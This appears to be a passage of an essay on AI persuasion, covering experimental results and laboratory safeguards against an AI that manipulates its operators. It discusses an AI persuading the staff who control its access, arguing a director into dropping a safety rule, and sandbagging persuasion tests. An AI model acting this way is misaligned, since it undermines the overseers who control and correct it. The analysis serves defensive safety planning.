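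Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how far an AI would shift people's views if it used the most persuasive combination of model, training, instructions and personal information. The estimated shift was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination they tested. Among people who initially disagreed, it was 26.5 points. About 30% of the AI's claims would be inaccurate.

### Newer models and the shape of the curve

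*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven newer models in two rounds with 19,145 people. In August 2025, conversations with AI increased support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate for college by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video lasting a minute or less increased it by 13.5 points. The conversations took longer than the video, so this shows that AI can persuade people more than a common campaign method does, but not that it persuades them more per minute.

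The November round tested newer models, but its results aren't directly comparable with August's because the AI argued the same side of an issue to everyone in August and against each participant's existing view in November. Both rounds included Grok 4, so we can compare the other models with it. The table shows how much each model increased the share of people who took its side on the minimum wage.

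| Developer and models | August 2025 (pp) | November 2025 (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4, then Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.9 | 16.7 |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | 11.7 | 14.5 |
| xAI: Grok 4 in both rounds | 12.7 | 10.7 |

In August, the other three models beat Grok 4 by 1.2 points on average, and in November their successors beat it by 4.2. This suggests that the newer models were more persuasive, but a change of that size could easily be due to chance.

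Chen and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on the idea that AI persuades mainly by supplying information. Telling the models to supply information made Claude and Grok more persuasive in both rounds, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. People's views changed more in conversations where the AI suggested an action, such as calling a state representative, but not in conversations with more sources and numbers. This doesn't prove that the suggestions worked, because the AI may have made them mainly to people it was already persuading.

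An earlier experiment with single messages suggested that persuasiveness was already levelling off as models grew. According to *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), the best models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Larger models seemed to be more persuasive only because they were better at completing the task, and the best models already had perfect scores on that. In later experiments, conversation was far more persuasive than a single message, so the single-message format probably explains part of the levelling off.

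If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.59 points, gaining another 10 points through size alone would take about two million times as much computing power. If computing power quadrupled every year, models would gain roughly one point a year. Gains from post-training are harder to extrapolate because it can add several points in a few months and then perhaps nothing.

In their later contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues measured an effect of about 13 points, higher than most 2025 results, but the conversations were longer and covered different issues. These studies can't rule out either steady growth or a plateau a few points above the current level. They also lag behind the technology, as Linch points out. Chen and colleagues, for example, added their second round because developers had released stronger models soon after the first began.

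### Altman's forecast

In October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". Fox News asked several commentators for their reactions. Aiden Buzzetti, who runs a political group, said there was "nothing to it right now". Christopher Alexander, an analyst, expected AI to get very good at identifying what persuades people, but not to find a hidden message that turned them into "mindless zombies".

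Alexander's view has held up well so far. No experiment has found a hidden message of that kind, and the reward model did learn to identify replies that persuade people.

Altman's forecast has come true for short text conversations between strangers, where AI now persuades better than expert humans even though no superintelligent AI is known to exist. It hasn't yet come true on a broader definition of superhuman persuasion, such as Linch's. Nobody can score the forecast precisely, because Altman didn't define the term or say how long "well before" was.

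By October 2025, Altman was more worried about persuasion that nobody intends. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he imagined the whole world talking to one model that gradually convinces people of something without any plan to do so. The interviewer, economist Tyler Cowen, replied that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade. But an AI could spend many more hours with each user than the few a week a professor has with each class.

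If Altman is right that AI will become superhuman at persuasion before it becomes superhuman at everything else, laboratories will have some time in between to test their protections. That would be much safer than first testing them against an AI that is superhuman at everything.

### Why a fixed gain in resistance matters less

Suppose people's resistance to a particular request follows a bell curve, and a person yields if the AI's push is stronger than her resistance. Hiring the top tenth of applicants on a weak screening test might raise average resistance by 0.35 standard deviations, as calculated earlier. The table shows the effect of that increase as the AI improves. The last two columns give the chance that at least one of 20 operators yields, if they respond independently.

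| AI's push, compared with average unscreened resistance | Unscreened people who yield | Screened people who yield | At least one of 20 unscreened | At least one of 20 screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations below | 0.13% | 0.04% | 3% | 1% |
| 2 below | 2.3% | 0.9% | 37% | 17% |
| Equal | 50% | 36% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 2 above | 98% | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

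Screening prevents about two-thirds of failures against the weakest AI and about 3% against the strongest. Training that raised everyone's resistance by a fixed amount would likewise be less effective against stronger AI.

In this model, screening delays the problem. Once the AI's push has grown by 0.35 standard deviations, screened operators yield as often as unscreened ones did before the increase. If the push grew by one standard deviation a year, this would take about four months. The delay can still be valuable if the laboratory uses it to put better protections in place.

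The model is an illustration, not a prediction. Nobody has measured resistance on a scale like this one, and resistance would differ between requests. Some people might also refuse certain requests however good the argument was, which a bell curve doesn't allow for.

### A ceiling on persuasion

There may be a limit to how far anyone can be persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues mention influential communication theories that imply hard psychological limits. Gelman, Bullock and Sood (2026) argue that little empirical evidence supports the idea that trivial and irrelevant stimuli easily sway voters. This is a good reason to doubt that an odd phrase or image could control someone, but a weaker reason to doubt that long, relevant arguments could persuade them.

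Reading speed is a more definite limit. If a person reads about 250 words a minute, one of the AI's 294-word messages takes more than a minute to read. A faster AI couldn't get more text into the same conversation, so to be more persuasive it would have to choose its words better.

Current results don't show a ceiling on how far people can be persuaded. Elite debaters moved people about 10 points in a short chat and improved little with coaching, but AI moved them further, so the debaters' plateau reflected the limits of their own skill rather than a limit in their listeners.

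Any limit on how persuasive AI can be would also have to be low to protect a laboratory. If AI could sway only people whose resistance was at least 3 standard deviations below average, a group of 20 operators would be fairly safe. If it could sway anyone with below-average resistance, at least one of the 20 would almost certainly yield.

### Protections that don't depend on resistance

Denying operators access to a model's weights should remain effective for much longer than screening or training them. But some people in the company have access, and others decide who gets it, so a persuasive AI has a reason to try to influence both groups through reports and colleagues.

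Limits on speed and length are less certain to keep working, because they reduce an AI's persuasive effect without removing it. They worked against models that persuaded people by supplying a lot of information. GPT-5 was most persuasive when it wasn't instructed to supply a lot of information, so limiting the amount of text might restrain a similar model less.

Making people wait a week before they act might remove about 20% of the persuasive effect, instead of the 4% estimated earlier. The new estimate is based on the 2025 experiments, in which Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the effect had faded at the constant rate implied by the later follow-up, about 80% would have remained. Persuasion therefore probably fades fastest at first, though the comparison is rough because the two follow-ups involved different models and issues.

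An institution can also refuse to act on conversation alone. For example, a laboratory could forbid anyone to expand an AI's permissions unless tests that the AI neither ran nor interpreted show that this is safe. The AI could then not gain permissions just by arguing well. Phil Siegel, another of the commentators Fox News interviewed, recommended treating AI like a human expert, whose knowledge people should respect but also test.

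This rule seems the most promising of the ideas because it doesn't require anyone to be hard to persuade. But it requires independent evidence, which becomes scarcer as AI does more of the research. If an AI wrote the test, ran it and summarised the results, the rule would achieve very little. People can also make exceptions, and an AI that can't persuade an operator to break the rule might persuade a director that the rule is out of date.

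### Whether protective AI improves as fast

AI systems that check facts or argue against one another should improve along with persuasive AI. The AI fact-checker in the 2025 experiments already agreed fairly well with professionals, with a correlation of 0.84 between their ratings. The most persuasive AI made 22 claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, so a fact-checker would have six or seven inaccurate claims to find each time.

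But a superintelligent AI could probably avoid most of those errors. False claims don't seem to have been necessary to persuade people on policy questions, so it might lose little influence there by keeping to the truth. Keeping to the truth would limit it more when it argued for something false. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o's effect fell by more than half when it had to be accurate. Fact-checking may therefore protect an operator better against a false conclusion, such as "this test was faulty", than against a one-sided case on a question of judgement.

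A laboratory could also use a reward model defensively. The same kind of model that picks the most persuasive of 12 replies could pick the least persuasive of the accurate replies, or warn an operator that a message is likely to change her mind. It would sometimes hold back good arguments along with bad ones, because both change minds. It might also not recognise a technique that was missing from its training conversations.

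Whether protective AI can keep up depends on how far a laboratory's trusted models lag behind the ones it is checking. If developers take a year to establish that a model is trustworthy, a protective assistant will always be a year old. That may not matter much when models improve slowly, but when they improve quickly, the assistant could be badly outmatched even though it is better than any previous assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues consider it an open question whether safeguards can keep pace with AI's persuasive power.

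### Testing without a superhuman persuader

Nobody can try a protection against an AI that doesn't exist, so a laboratory has to use substitutes.

In text conversations, expert humans are now weaker manipulators than the AI an operator already works with, so they are no longer the obvious choice for testing protections. They are still useful for testing approaches that AI experiments have largely left out, such as a con artist phoning an operator, meeting her for lunch or befriending her over several months. A protection that fails against a human will probably fail against a superintelligent AI too, but success against a human is only weak evidence that it will hold against the AI.

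For tests of manipulation through text, current AI models are the best available substitute for more capable ones, provided that testers bring out their full ability, which they can easily fail to do. Of the four models in Chen and colleagues' November round, GPT-5 was the least persuasive when told to supply facts and the most persuasive when it wasn't. A laboratory that tested it only with instructions to supply facts would have badly underestimated it.

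Testers should therefore try many instructions and also train a model to persuade. Training one creates a dangerous system, and the test data could help others build their own. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't share its persuasion transcripts with third parties, partly because people could use transcripts labelled with their results to train persuasive models. This precaution is sensible, but it makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

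A third option, from the whisperer proposal, is to have a strong model try to steer a weaker model instead of a human. This puts no person at risk, and the laboratory can run millions of conversations and vary the gap in ability. It could test, for instance, whether rewording messages still helps when the persuader is ten times as large as its target.

However, language models have weaknesses that people don't share. The whisperer proposal estimates a 65% chance that the strong model would find inputs that work like adversarial images, instead of persuading its target in ordinary conversation. A protection that blocked such inputs might not help a tired engineer at all. These tests could help a laboratory discard bad ideas with little effort, but it would still need to try the good ones on people.

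Repeating the same test with each new model would give more warning than any single result. Suppose three successive models persuade 0.1%, 0.5% and 2% of protected volunteers to break a rule that matters to them. On the bell curve used above, the AI's push has grown by about half a standard deviation each time. If that continued, the next model would succeed with about 6% of people and the one after with about 16%.

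Rates as low as 0.1% are hard to measure, though, and the forecast would be wrong if the next model found a new way to influence people or deliberately underperformed on the test. A laboratory would therefore be unwise to give operators wider access just because the trend looked safe.
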